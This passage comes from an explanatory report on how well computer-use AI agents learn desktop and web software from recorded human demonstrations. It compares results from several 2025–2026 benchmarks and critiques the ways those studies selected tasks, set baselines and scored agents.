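Some of the tasks use specialist programs, including KiCad for circuit boards, FreeCAD for mechanical parts and 3D Slicer for medical scans. Agents could often operate these programs but not tell whether the result was right. In the FreeCAD task, they read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a plausible support bracket with the wrong geometry. Another agent, asked to black out every spider in a gameplay video, switched from the video editor to a script. It estimated the spiders' positions from sampled frames and covered the wrong side of the picture in one segment. On the 30 tasks that involve editing images, sound, video or 3D models, Claude Opus 4.7 had a strict success rate of 13.3% and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 6.7%.

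Agents can also fail at expert work in a familiar type of program. Snorkel AI also lists results for MBABench 2.0, which has 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, 15.8%. Spreadsheets are among the programs where agents do best on OSWorld's short tasks by writing scripts, so most of the difficulty here probably comes from the finance.

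### Learning the controls by trial

In all these tests, the agent can draw on what it knows about similar programs. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, removes most of that help. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the environments, while the best model scored about 0.5% when they were released in March.

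By September the results had changed. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims a score of 99.9% for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the ARC Prize Foundation published on the same day, reports two scores from different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models on equal terms, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

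The difference therefore doesn't reflect progress over time. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the 99.9% figure may better indicate what a customer gets from a product that includes OpenAI's features.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, tested a narrower kind of learning by trial, and the same model did much worse. Their benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, has six short tasks in three matched pairs, with 150 test cases for each task. In the ordinary version of the Drag task, the agent uses a normal cursor to pull an object into its matching outline. In the other version, the pointer stays at the centre of the screen and the scene moves, as in a first-person game. The object then moves by

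Δp = g · Δu

where Δu is the mouse movement, Δp is the movement of the object and g is a hidden number that changes from case to case. If the agent moves the mouse 100 pixels and the object travels 60, then g is 0.6, and covering the remaining 90 pixels takes a mouse movement of 150. No screenshot reveals g. The agent has to make a trial move and compare what it did with what happened.

In the Ten-Choice task, ten identical items show their labels only when the pointer is over them, and the agent has to click the one with a given label. The Rotation task is to turn part of a picture until it fits its surroundings, with a control whose strength and direction are unknown. The success rates were:

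| Task | What is hidden | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag, normal cursor | Nothing | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Drag, moving scene | How far the object moves | 2.0% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Ten-Choice, normal cursor | The labels | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ten-Choice, moving scene | The labels and how far the scene moves | 56.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Rotation, inner ring | How far and which way the picture turns | 65.3% | 18.0% | 32.7% |
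| Rotation, outer ring | How far and which way the picture turns | 56.7% | 5.3% | 16.7% |

These models easily find information that appears when they hover over an item, but they are poor at working out how an unfamiliar control responds. Sometimes an agent pressed, moved and released the mouse in one action, so it saw the result only when it was too late to adjust. In other cases Astra aligned the picture correctly and then kept turning it.

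Part of the problem is that the models do not explore unless someone tells them to. Lu and colleagues added two sentences to Astra's instructions, telling it to explore first and explaining that the view was first-person. Its successes rose from 28 to 41 out of 50 on Ten-Choice and from 1 to 11 out of 50 on Drag. They added both hints together, so it is unclear which one helped.

Training helped more. Lu and colleagues took a small model that had failed almost every case and trained it on 24,000 successful runs, 4,000 for each task. It then succeeded in 41.3% of the Drag cases with a moving scene, and reinforcement learning on the two Drag tasks raised that to 92.0%. Models can therefore learn this kind of control, but this one learned it from thousands of examples of the same tasks, far more than a user could record.

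An expense portal rarely has controls like these, although the 3D view in a design program might. An agent can learn most of what it doesn't know about a portal by opening menus and reading labels and messages. The exceptions are rules that take effect only after an irreversible step, such as the lock triggered by the employee's confirmation box. An agent cannot safely discover these rules by trial.

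## What do benchmarks of learning from demonstration measure?

A recorded demonstration can show an agent that ticking the confirmation box locks the expense form, which it could not safely discover by trial. Researchers measure how much demonstrations help by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. In *Work2Skill* and *UI-Mate*, both from 2026, the effect of one demonstration on an agent's average score ranged from a loss of nearly 3 points out of 100 to a gain of about 25. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, scored them and converted the recordings. In all three experiments in *UI-Mate*, the agent did worse on some tasks with a demonstration than without one.

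### Running every task twice

To test whether the employee's recording helps an agent file her Lyon claim, a researcher can run the agent twice. The agent first gets only the written request. The researcher then resets the portal and runs the agent again with both the request and the recording. A script scores each result.

The paired protocol in *UI-Mate* uses the same instruction, starting state, maximum number of steps and checking script in both runs. If the second run started from a half-finished claim, a higher score might not be due to the recording.

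The Tencent team allowed 200 steps per task when it compared models on instructions alone, but 1,000 in its demonstration experiments. With a demonstration, its larger model, UI-Mate-27B, averaged more than 200 steps on 19 of 33 office tasks. A 200-step limit would have cut many of those runs short, and the measured benefit of demonstrations would probably have been smaller.

The script has to stay the same too. On one long task, UI-Mate-27B's scores are all multiples of 1/18 and Kimi K2.6's are multiples of 1/19, so the two models were evidently scored on slightly different lists of checks. Each model's scores with and without the demonstration are still comparable, but the two models' scores on that task are not quite comparable with each other.

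Agents also vary from run to run, so the team ran every task three or five times under each condition and averaged the results.

Even a careful paired test changes more than the information available to the agent. DemoCUA, UI-Mate's demonstration system, also gives the agent a checklist of subtasks, which might help on its own by reminding it what remains to be done. Running the agent with a checklist it wrote itself from the instruction could separate this effect from that of the demonstration's information. On the longest tasks, the guided agent received online tutorials as well as a recording, so the gain there can't be credited to the recording alone.

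### Strict success, partial score and gain

Strict success counts only the tasks that an agent completes in full, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint it meets:

S = (Σ wᵢcᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the score on checkpoint i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight. For the expense claim, a script might give a weight of 5 to the receipts, 3 to the cost centre and 2 to a message to the manager. An agent that enters every receipt and sends the message but picks the wrong cost centre scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 70%, on this measure and zero on strict success.

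The paired gain is S₁ − S₀, where S₀ is the score without the demonstration and S₁ is the score with it. It is hard to compare between tests, because an agent that starts at 80% can gain 20 points at most. The normalised gain corrects for this by dividing by the room left:

g = (S₁ − S₀) / (100 − S₀)

An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 60% has a normalised gain of 50%, and so does one whose rate rises from 80% to 90%. In both cases, the demonstration removed half of the failures.

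Normalised gain is calculated relative to a perfect score, which is impossible to reach if some of the checking scripts are wrong. It also becomes erratic near the top of the scale, where an agent that slips from 95% to 90% has a normalised gain of −100%.

### OSWorkerBench

The Tencent team built OSWorkerBench partly to run such paired tests. Its 100 office tasks use 41 applications, many of them working imitations of commercial products. Slack appears in 65 tasks and Gmail in 34. Sales and customer support account for 27 tasks, and human resources and finance for 17 each.

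Nearly every task requires the agent to carry information between programs. To arrange a job interview, for example, the agent has to use the candidate's record in the recruitment system to decide whom to schedule, check the calendar for possible times, and put the confirmed time in an email and a Slack message. An agent that picks the wrong candidate at the start can fail even if it does everything else correctly.

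Each task has between one and 13 checkpoints. Before accepting a scoring script, the team tested it on states whose correct scores it knew. The untouched starting state had to score 0 and a perfect result 1, and the team also tried wrong values, missing steps and unwanted extra actions. An audit of a separate set of scripts, made for training, found that about 18% of those that had passed an automatic filter still misjudged the task, most often by rejecting acceptable answers.

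All 100 tasks can also be used as an ordinary instruction-only test. The next table gives those results, including strict success on the 67 tasks that require remembering changing information and the 49 that require moving substantial information across at least three applications. Some tasks are in both groups.

| Model | Strict success, all tasks | Strict success, memory tasks | Strict success, cross-application tasks | Partial score, all tasks |
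|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0% | 67.2% | 65.3% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.0% | 55.2% | 53.1% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0% | 50.8% | 42.9% | 81.5% |
| UI-Mate-27B | 41.0% | 32.8% | 28.6% | 76.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.7% | 25.4% | 18.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 12.9% | 7.5% | 52.4% |

Partial scores make the difference between the models look much smaller. UI-Mate-27B is less than 5 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 on partial score but 14 points behind on strict success. It often leaves out something near the end, such as a field or a final notification.

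GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 29 of the 100 tasks, so demonstrations have less room to improve its score than the scores of UI-Mate-27B and Kimi K2.6, the weaker models that the Tencent team tested with demonstrations.

### What one demonstration added

*UI-Mate* has three experiments in which the agent received a demonstration of the same task it then had to do. The first used 33 tasks from OSWorkerBench, each involving three to five applications. The second used 30 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of short tasks in common desktop programs. The third, GameDev, used ten very long tasks, for which the human demonstrations averaged 239 steps. Eight were in the game-making program Godot, one in the note-taking program Obsidian and one in the mapping program QGIS.

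The first four columns below come from *UI-Mate*, and the normalised gains follow from them.

| Test | Model | Without demonstration | With demonstration | Paired gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 office tasks, strict success | UI-Mate-27B | 17.2% | 35.4% | 18.2 | 22% |
| 33 office tasks, partial score | UI-Mate-27B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 13.3 | 41% |
| 30 OSWorld tasks, average score | UI-Mate-27B | 40.3% | 65.8% | 25.5 | 43% |
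| 10 long tasks, partial score | UI-Mate-27B | 76.8% | 81.2% | 4.4 | 19% |
| 10 long tasks, partial score | Kimi K2.6 | 83.5% | 88.5% | 5.0 | 30% |

The first two rows describe the same runs. With a demonstration, the agent earned about two-fifths of the points it had missed without one, but turned only about a fifth of its failures into complete successes. It fully completed 17 of 99 attempts without a demonstration and 35 of 99 with one.

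On the office tasks, the demonstrations mostly helped by keeping the agent from stopping too early. One task was to sort six emails from potential customers and then, for each one that qualified, update the sales records, create a calendar event and post to Slack. Without a demonstration, the agent sorted all six correctly but processed only one of the two most promising customers before declaring the job done. With a demonstration, its average score rose from 53% to 98%, although the demonstration did not specify which customers to process. Across the 33 tasks, the average run grew from 173 to 216 steps because the agent did more of the work.

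In Godot, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without the demonstration, it found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level instead of to the reusable template. The two operations look nearly identical on the screen. The recording showed the person opening the template first, and the agent that had seen it avoided the mistake by doing the same.

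The office result is unlikely to be luck. Scores rose on 28 tasks, fell on four and stayed the same on one. If demonstrations made no difference, so that a rise and a fall were equally likely on each task, a split at least as favourable as 28 to 4 would happen about once in 100,000 experiments. The evidence from the ten long tasks is much weaker. UI-Mate-27B improved on four and got worse on three, and a split at least that favourable would happen by chance half the time. Three of the ten tasks left no room for improvement because the agent already completed them perfectly. Kimi K2.6 improved on six and got worse on one, which is better evidence but still from only ten tasks.

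These demonstrations were also very good. A capable agent recorded a first version of each, and human annotators then completed unfinished parts, cut detours and removed answers such as data values. The employee's own recording would include detours, such as opening the wrong folder.

### Tasks that went worse

The demonstration raised the score on 18 of the 30 OSWorld tasks, made no difference on eight and lowered it on four. In the worst case, UI-Mate-27B completed a task in all five attempts without the demonstration and in none of five with it. On a word-processing task, its successes fell from two in five attempts to none.

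The office tasks show the same pattern. The agent's score on one fell from 53% to 18%, even though it took about 90 more steps. Its score also fell to 82% on the only task where it had scored 100% in every run without help. The Tencent team suggests that a demonstration hurts performance when the agent misapplies the recorded procedure or when the procedure conflicts with what is on the screen.

An average gain therefore combines tasks where the recording supplied something missing with tasks where it led the agent away from a method that worked. This makes the average a poor guide to whether a demonstration will help with one particular job. The employee would have to test the agent on her own claims with and without a demonstration, more than once each. Scores on one long Obsidian task ranged from 33% to 80% across five identical runs without a demonstration, so a single comparison could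 easily make a harmful demonstration look helpful, or the reverse.

Demonstrations made the agent more consistent overall. The number of OSWorld tasks it completed fully in all five attempts rose from six to 14.

### How the choice of tasks changes the result

The Tencent team chose the 30 OSWorld tasks because UI-Mate-27B had failed them without a demonstration and a stronger agent could solve them. Yet when the team reran the model on these tasks, still without a demonstration, it scored 40.3%.

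When cases are selected for a bad result and measured again, the results tend to improve because some of the failures were bad luck. An agent that completes a task nine times in ten will occasionally fail it, and the task will then enter the selected set, but the agent has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding in all of the next five attempts. A benchmark of several hundred tasks may contain dozens like this. Of the 30 tasks, UI-Mate-27B completed six in all five new attempts without help.

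The team ran the model again without demonstrations to get a baseline, and measured a gain of 25.5 points. Treating the original failures as a baseline of zero would have overstated the gain as 65.8 points.

The clearest evidence that demonstrations work comes from the 11 tasks on which the model scored zero in all five new attempts without help. With a demonstration, it completed four of these tasks every time, three sometimes, and four never. Its average score rose from 0% to 44%. Luck can't plausibly explain four tasks going from no successes in five attempts to five in five.

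The gain over the whole benchmark is a different matter. OSWorld has 361 usable tasks. If demonstrations help on the 30 selected tasks and have no effect on the others, the average gain is

30 × 25.5 / 361 ≈ 2.1 points.

That would take UI-Mate-27B from 77.0% to about 79.1%, a normalised gain of roughly 9%. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since a recording might also help with some of the failed tasks that the team did not select. But recordings can also hurt performance on tasks that the agent already completes, and an average loss of 2.3 points on the other 331 tasks would cancel the gain.

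The same calculation gives a larger figure for OSWorkerBench, where an 18.2-point gain on the 33 tasks alone would raise strict success over all 100 tasks by 6 points. These tasks are also harder than average for UI-Mate-27B, which completed 41.0% of the whole benchmark but only 17.2% of this subset, even with the larger step budget.

*Work2Skill* comes closest to a direct measurement on OSWorld. Its 286 tasks exclude impossible tasks and tasks without a good recording, but the researchers did not choose tasks because agents had failed them. Giving an agent a skill made from a recording of the same task raised its average score by 3.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model. The typical gain in common desktop programs is therefore a few points, although the gain may be very large on a task that the agent cannot otherwise do.

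### Instruction Agent

In *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025), an agent completed 60% of a set of OSWorld tasks that three leading agents had all failed. The Microsoft team did no training and used one human recording per task.

The agent follows the recording more strictly than DemoCUA does. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a sentence for each recorded action, using the screenshots before and after it. The agent then works through the sentences in order. A smaller model finds the right place on the screen, and GPT-4o writes the code for the click. A verifier then compares the screen before and after, and if the step has failed, a backtracker tries to restore the earlier screen so the agent can try again.

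These checks matter most on long jobs. In one example, the agent had to follow 21 steps of instructions to bookmark several researchers' web pages. If it got each step right 95% of the time and could not recover from mistakes, it would finish only 34% of the time (0.95²¹). Without the backtracker, the agent's success rate fell from 60% to 45%, and without either component it fell to 40%. The test had only 20 tasks, so the drop from 45% to 40% is a single task.

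The instructions for the bookmarking task also gave the names of the folder to create and the researchers to click on, so the agent did not have to work out anything about the request. The annotators for *UI-Mate* removed details of this kind from their demonstrations. The two results therefore measure somewhat different abilities.

The comparison with other agents is the weakest part of the study. Li and colleagues took three openly available agents near the top of the OSWorld leaderboard on 1 May 2025 and found that all three had failed the same 130 of the 369 tasks. They drew 20 of those tasks at random for their comparison. Each of the three agents therefore scores 0% in the results table because the researchers chose only tasks it had already failed. The researchers also never ran their own agent without a demonstration, so the study doesn't measure how much demonstrations improve that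 agent's performance on the same tasks.

The three agents would probably have scored above zero in a second run, but well below the 40% that UI-Mate-27B scored in its second run, because a task qualified only if all three agents failed it. If each agent could do a task half the time, all three would fail it only one time in eight. So the demonstrations probably accounted for most of the 60%, but the study can't show how much.

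Even the 60% is uncertain, because it comes from 12 successes in only 20 tasks. The true rate across all 130 tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. At 60%, the agent would complete 78 tasks, which is 21% of the whole benchmark. This is ten times the whole-benchmark figure for *UI-Mate*, mainly because the agents of early 2025 left far more tasks undone.

Later models have removed much of that room. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, equivalent to about 50 failures in 361 tasks. Even if all of them were among the 130 tasks, the model would have completed at least 70 of the 130 from instructions alone. Some of the change comes from corrections to the tasks, but most of it is probably due to better models. Agents without recordings seem to have improved in about 15 months by roughly as much as demonstrations helped in 2025.

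Li and colleagues also compare their 60% with the human score of 72.36%. The human score covers the whole benchmark, not just these 20 tasks, and so includes tasks that agents find easy.

### One recording, several different gains

A paired gain depends on the method that converts the recording as well as on the recording itself. *Work2Skill* shows this most clearly, because its researchers gave the same recordings to three methods and added the resulting text to the same agents. The other two methods were adapted versions of ShowUI-Aloha, which writes a commentary on each action, and Demo2Tutorial, which writes a software tutorial. On the 286 OSWorld tasks, the changes in average score were:

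| Model | Score without guidance | Work2Skill | Demo2Tutorial | ShowUI-Aloha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5 | +7.5 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.2 | +3.1 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 32.5 | +3.8 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.5 | +5.9 | −1.0 | −2.7 |

The ShowUI-Aloha text lowered the score of every model, which shows that a recording of the right task, made by someone who completed it, can make an agent perform worse. The result does not show that the original system is bad, since the researchers used only its text and left out the planner that normally works with it. They also designed the method that ranked first. Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little benefit from putting expert demonstrations directly into a model's input.

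The normalised gains from the Work2Skill column are 29% for GPT-5.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.8, 6% for the larger Qwen model and 8% for the smaller one. The weak models had the most to gain but closed the smallest share of the gap. Knowing the procedure is evidently not enough for an agent that often can't carry out the steps.

It also matters which model writes the skill. On the 64 personal and office tasks in *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5 gained 10.5 points in average score from skills it had written itself, but only 1.1 points from skills that the smaller Qwen model wrote from the same recordings. Measured by strict success, GPT-5.5 still completed ten more tasks with Qwen's skills than with none. Since its average score rose so little, it must have lost points on other tasks. Qwen's skills look nearly useless by average score but clearly helpful by strict success.

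### What the tests leave out

None of these papers tests software that was absent from the models' training data. The OSWorld tasks use programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice, and Godot and QGIS have extensive public documentation. The office tools in OSWorkerBench imitate products that millions of people use, though their exact screens may be new to a model. The gains were therefore measured on software that the agents already knew something about. A recording might help much more in a portal that only one firm uses, because the agent would start with less knowledge, or it might help less, because the agent would have no general knowledge to fill the gaps between the recorded steps.

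The 2026 papers also give only one demonstration per task, so they can't show how quickly an agent improves with more. *LearnAct* (2025), a study of phone apps, gave up to three. Its main test used 251 tasks in nine apps, including Gmail, Booking and Yelp. Each model received demonstrations of similar tasks in the same app and had to predict the next action at every step. The table shows how often its prediction matched the recorded action.

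| Model | No demonstration | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 51.7% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 79.4% |

The first demonstration made the most difference for all three models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 38 points from three demonstrations, 32 of them from the first. UI-TARS-7B-SFT, which its developers had already trained on graphical interfaces, did slightly worse with two or three than with one. But the researchers picked demonstrations of the most similar tasks first, so the second and third were less relevant. The test therefore can't separate the effect of adding demonstrations from the effect of lower relevance. Later demonstrations might help more if they were chosen to cover different situations.

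Step accuracy is also a poor measure of whether an agent can finish a task. It counts a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded one, and it counts a sensible alternative route as wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly tripled its step accuracy with demonstrations, but it completed so few tasks in early trials that the researchers left it out of the live test. The other two models were tested live on 101 tasks in 20 apps, with at most one demonstration per task. Qwen2-VL-7B went from completing 9.9% of tasks to 21.1%, and UI-TARS-7B-SFT from 18.1% to 32.8%. Both models are old and small by 2026 standards, and *LearnAct* has no live results for two or three demonstrations.

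The papers also do not measure how fast people learn the same software. People made or edited many of the demonstrations, but they already knew how to do the tasks, so the step counts for their recordings do not measure learning. The students behind OSWorld's human score worked from written instructions, not recordings. It is therefore unclear whether a strict success rate of 35% after one demonstration is far below what a new employee would achieve or close to it. Researchers could find out by showing the same recording to people who had never used the program, resetting the task and scoring their attempts with the same script.

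## Does a demonstration carry over to a different task?

The employee has recorded the Lyon claim, but she wants the agent to do the Turin claim and, later, claims that finance has rejected. Most of the gains in the previous section came from agents that had a recording of the same task they were tested on. Fewer studies change the task between the recording and the test, and most of those change only the data. One demonstration still helped in these studies, usually raising success by 5 to 16 percentage points. When the demonstration shows a different task in the same software, the gains are smaller and the evidence is more limited.

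### From a few receipts to the whole stack

OS-Marathon, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, contains 100 repetitive jobs that each take a person roughly 50 to 200 steps. They include entering receipts, grading a class's exam papers and listing a traveller's bookings on an insurance form. The demonstration given to GraphDemo covers only a few of the items, so the agent has to apply the procedure to receipts it has not seen handled, which is close to what the employee wants for Turin.

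The scripts score both individual form fields and subtasks. A subtask counts as a success only if everything for that item is right, such as the date, amount and currency of one receipt. The next table gives subtask success. Agent S2.5 is an openly available agent framework, here running on GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 is a newer model with computer use built in. The human scores come from five people who had not helped prepare the tasks.

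| Type of job | Agent S2.5, no demonstration | Agent S2.5, one demonstration | GPT-5.4, no demonstration | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40.0% | 60.4% | 61.2% | 82.8% |
| Academic credentials | 37.1% | 46.7% | 56.0% | 75.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 16.2% | 35.4% | 76.8% |
| Note taking | 34.7% | 46.7% | 65.7% | 88.3% |
| Insurance | 14.8% | 36.4% | 38.6% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 25.3% | 41.2% | 51.4% | 80.5% |

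One demonstration raised the agent's overall score by 16 points and helped with every type of job. It also raised the score of a much weaker model, GPT-5.4 Mini, from 7.4% to 18.7%.

The demonstration closed about 60% of the gap between Agent S2.5 and GPT-5.4 in subtask success and half of the gap in field success, where Agent S2.5 rose from 33.9% to 51.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.3%. With the demonstration, Agent S2.5 finished within about 2 points of GPT-5.4 on business and insurance jobs but was still 19 points behind on education and note taking. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the demonstration lifts weaker agents "close to" the best current performance is therefore true for business and insurance but overstated overall.

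GPT-5.4 also had no demonstration. Both weaker models gained from one, so GPT-5.4 might have gained too, and the gap between the agents might then have stayed about the same. The result shows that an older model with a demonstration can sometimes match a newer model without one.

The baseline is also a little uncertain. In another table in the paper, the same agent scores 23.4% without a demonstration. The whole difference comes from the business jobs, where it scores 30.6% instead of 40.0%. Depending on which baseline is right, the gain is 16 or 18 points overall and 20 or 30 points on business jobs.

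A claim with two correct receipts out of five is no use to the employee, so success on whole jobs matters more to her. Without a demonstration, Agent S2.5 finished 2.8% of the jobs and GPT-5.4 finished 11.5%, while people finished 82.6%. People scored slightly higher on whole jobs than on subtasks, so the two averages probably weight the jobs differently. The paper gives no whole-job score for an agent with a demonstration. GPT-5.4's subtask score was 51.4%, so an agent with a subtask score of 41.2% probably finished fewer than 11.5% of the jobs.

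The figures are low partly because agents stop too soon. A portal may show "Invoice submitted successfully" after the first receipt, and an agent can take this to mean the whole job is done. Agents also skip final steps that nobody mentioned, such as filling in a summary of expenses by type.

Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as coming "at a low cost", which is true of recording the demonstration but less clearly true of running the agent. Agent S2.5 costs roughly $5 to $10 per job, and the cost rises with the number of receipts. Wu and colleagues leave open how a demonstration could reduce it.

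### The same Salesforce task with different values

A more direct test gives some agents a recording of the exact task and others a recording of the same task with different values. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) ran such a test on Salesforce, which many companies use to manage customers and sales. The team at Salesforce interviewed people who work with the product and turned their routine work into 60 templates, such as setting who inside and outside the company can see a given type of record. The team then filled in each template with five sets of values to make 300 tasks.

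Each template had two demonstrations. For each one, a person carried out the task and GPT-5 condensed the log into a short plan, such as "Navigate to Users > Queues" followed by the names to enter. The agent received both plans and had to work out which one to use. For some tasks, one of the plans was for exactly that task. For the others, both plans came from the same template with different values, so the agent had to keep the steps and replace the details.

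The paper gives each agent's success rate with demonstrations and the relative change from its success rate without them. The percentage-point gains below are calculated from those figures. The browser agents read a list of the web page's elements as well as a screenshot, while the other agents see only the screen.

| Agent | Success with exact plan | Gain | Success with similar plans only | Gain |
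|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, browser | 50% | +4 | 50% | +6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 47% | +19 | 45% | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, browser | 42% | +9 | 51% | +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, screen | 48% | +18 | 47% | +14 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent, screen | 31% | +12 | 26% | +9 |
| Agent S2.5 with GPT-5, screen | 38% | −6 | 44% | +10 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, screen | 13% | +12 | 5% | +3 |
| OpenCUA-7B, screen | 5% | +4 | 5% | +5 |

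The exact plan added 9 points on average and the similar plans added 8. Four agents gained more from the exact plan and four gained more from the similar ones. With 100 to 150 tasks in each group, the figure for any one agent could easily be off by 5 points, but across all eight there is little sign that changing the values reduced the gain.

This is probably because the agents mostly lacked a route through the software. Salesforce has many settings pages, and one of the tasks takes a person 31 steps across eight of them. The route is the same whatever the new queue is called. Dai and colleagues found that the plans helped mainly with planning and did little for clicking. In one run, Claude made a mistake that a better demonstration would not have prevented. It clicked on the word "Add" beside the button instead of the button itself, then read its own log, assumed the click had worked and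 went on to the next step.

The agents also copied unhelpful habits. One agent working without a plan opened the reports page by clicking the "Reports" tab. When it had a plan, it opened a menu, searched for "Reports" and clicked the result, because the person in the recording had done that. The person had learned this longer route from Salesforce's own training site.

The headline gains in *SCUBA* are somewhat too large because about 40 of the 300 tasks seem to be missing from the success rates with demonstrations. Those rates are exact fractions of 260, such as 140/260 for GPT-5 in a browser. Claude Sonnet 4 rose 21 points, from 27.0% on all 300 tasks without demonstrations to 47.7% with them. On the tasks that had demonstrations, it scored about 31% without them, so the like-for-like gain is nearer 17 points. GPT-5 in a browser, the best agent, gained little, going from 51.3% to 53.9%.

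Salesforce also publishes a lot of training material for users, so the models' training data probably already covered many of these pages, and the plans gave them less new information.

### Smaller tests with changed requirements

*Work2Skill* reports two kinds of results, and its headline gains of 3 to 11 points in average score come from agents that repeated the recorded task.

In *Work2Skill*, strict success rose by 6 to 9 points on the altered tasks, or only four to six of the 64 tasks. On the recorded versions, GPT-5.5 gained 25 points, or 16 tasks. This suggests that much of the benefit disappears when a task's details change, unlike in the Salesforce results.

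The difference may come from what the recordings contain. A recording of the same task can show which of the user's records or documents is the right one, and that information is useless once the task changes. Or GPT-5.5 may have had more room to improve on the recorded tasks. The changes do not seem to have hurt Claude Opus 4.8. With skills, it completed 32 of the recorded tasks and 35 of the altered ones, although the altered tasks may have been a little easier.

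ShowUI-Aloha had the largest gain in this group, with eight more successes on its 30 tasks with changed file names and folders. If demonstrations made no difference, a gain at least this large would occur in about one in 29 experiments, treating the two sets of runs as independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues say that their agent copes with changed layouts and unexpected pop-ups, but changing file names does not test this.

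### A different task in the same app

LearnGUI, the benchmark in *LearnAct*, is closer to the case where the employee shows the agent how to file a claim and then asks it to approve one. Its main test gives the model recordings of other tasks in the same app. *LearnAct* also scores how similar the screens and the actions in each recorded task are to those in the tested task.

The top 30% of scores counted as high similarity and the rest as low. In a smart-home app, dimming two different living-room lights involves similar screens and similar actions. Setting a schedule for the lights and then for the thermostat involves similar actions on different screens. Checking the security camera and creating a scene that coordinates several devices have little in common.

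The table shows how many points one demonstration added to step accuracy.

| Screens | Actions | Test tasks | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2-VL-7B | UI-TARS-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | 37 | +35.6 | +23.2 | +6.3 | +6.6 |
| Similar | Different | 49 | +33.2 | +17.6 | +5.5 | +6.4 |
| Different | Similar | 56 | +30.5 | +25.1 | +5.4 | +5.9 |
| Different | Different | 109 | +29.3 | +15.6 | +4.3 | +2.8 |

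All four models gained least when both the screens and the actions differed, but they still gained something. Compared with the most similar tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 82% of its gain, the Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about two-thirds, and UI-TARS kept 42%. (The table leaves out a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its figures for the four groups do not add up to its overall gain.)

Many of the "different" pairs in the bottom row still had a lot in common. The cut-off for similar screens was 0.94 out of 1, and the average pair in the test scored 0.87. The researchers had also discarded tasks that had no close match in the same app. Filing a claim and approving one might be less alike than most of these pairs.

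### What any recording from the same app adds

*LearnAct* includes a control in which the model received recordings chosen at random from the same app instead of the most similar ones. The table gives step accuracy in each case.

| Model | No recording | One random | One similar | Three random | Three similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 41.6% | 51.7% | 44.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 49.8% | 57.5% | 51.6% | 58.9% |
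| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 40.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.8% | 74.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% | 79.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 77.5% | 80.1% | 82.8% | 80.6% | 82.1% |

A random recording gave between 42% and 69% of the gain from a similar one. The models may have learned something general about the app, such as where its menus are. The Gemini models may instead have learned how to write their answers, since any recording shows this by including the pixel position of every click. With one demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Pro's choice of action type improved by only 9 to 14 points, while its rate of fully correct actions, including the position, improved by 29 to 36.

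A recording from a different app would distinguish between the two explanations, but LearnGUI only pairs tasks from the same app. The Qwen and UI-TARS results are probably a better guide to what a model learns about the software, because those models had already been trained on 2,001 tasks in the benchmark's format. They gained 2 to 3 points from a random recording and about 5 from a similar one.

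Later demonstrations added little in the previous section, but they were also less relevant than the first, so lower relevance could have been the reason. The random recordings do not get less relevant as more are added, yet going from one to three of them raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.6 points. More recordings of the same kind evidently don't help much. LearnGUI does not test recordings chosen to cover different situations.

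A few points of step accuracy can matter a good deal over a whole task. The test tasks average about 14 steps, so if steps were independent, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 82.8% would raise the chance of matching the whole recording from about 3% to about 7%. The real chance of finishing is higher in both cases, since routes other than the recorded one can also work.

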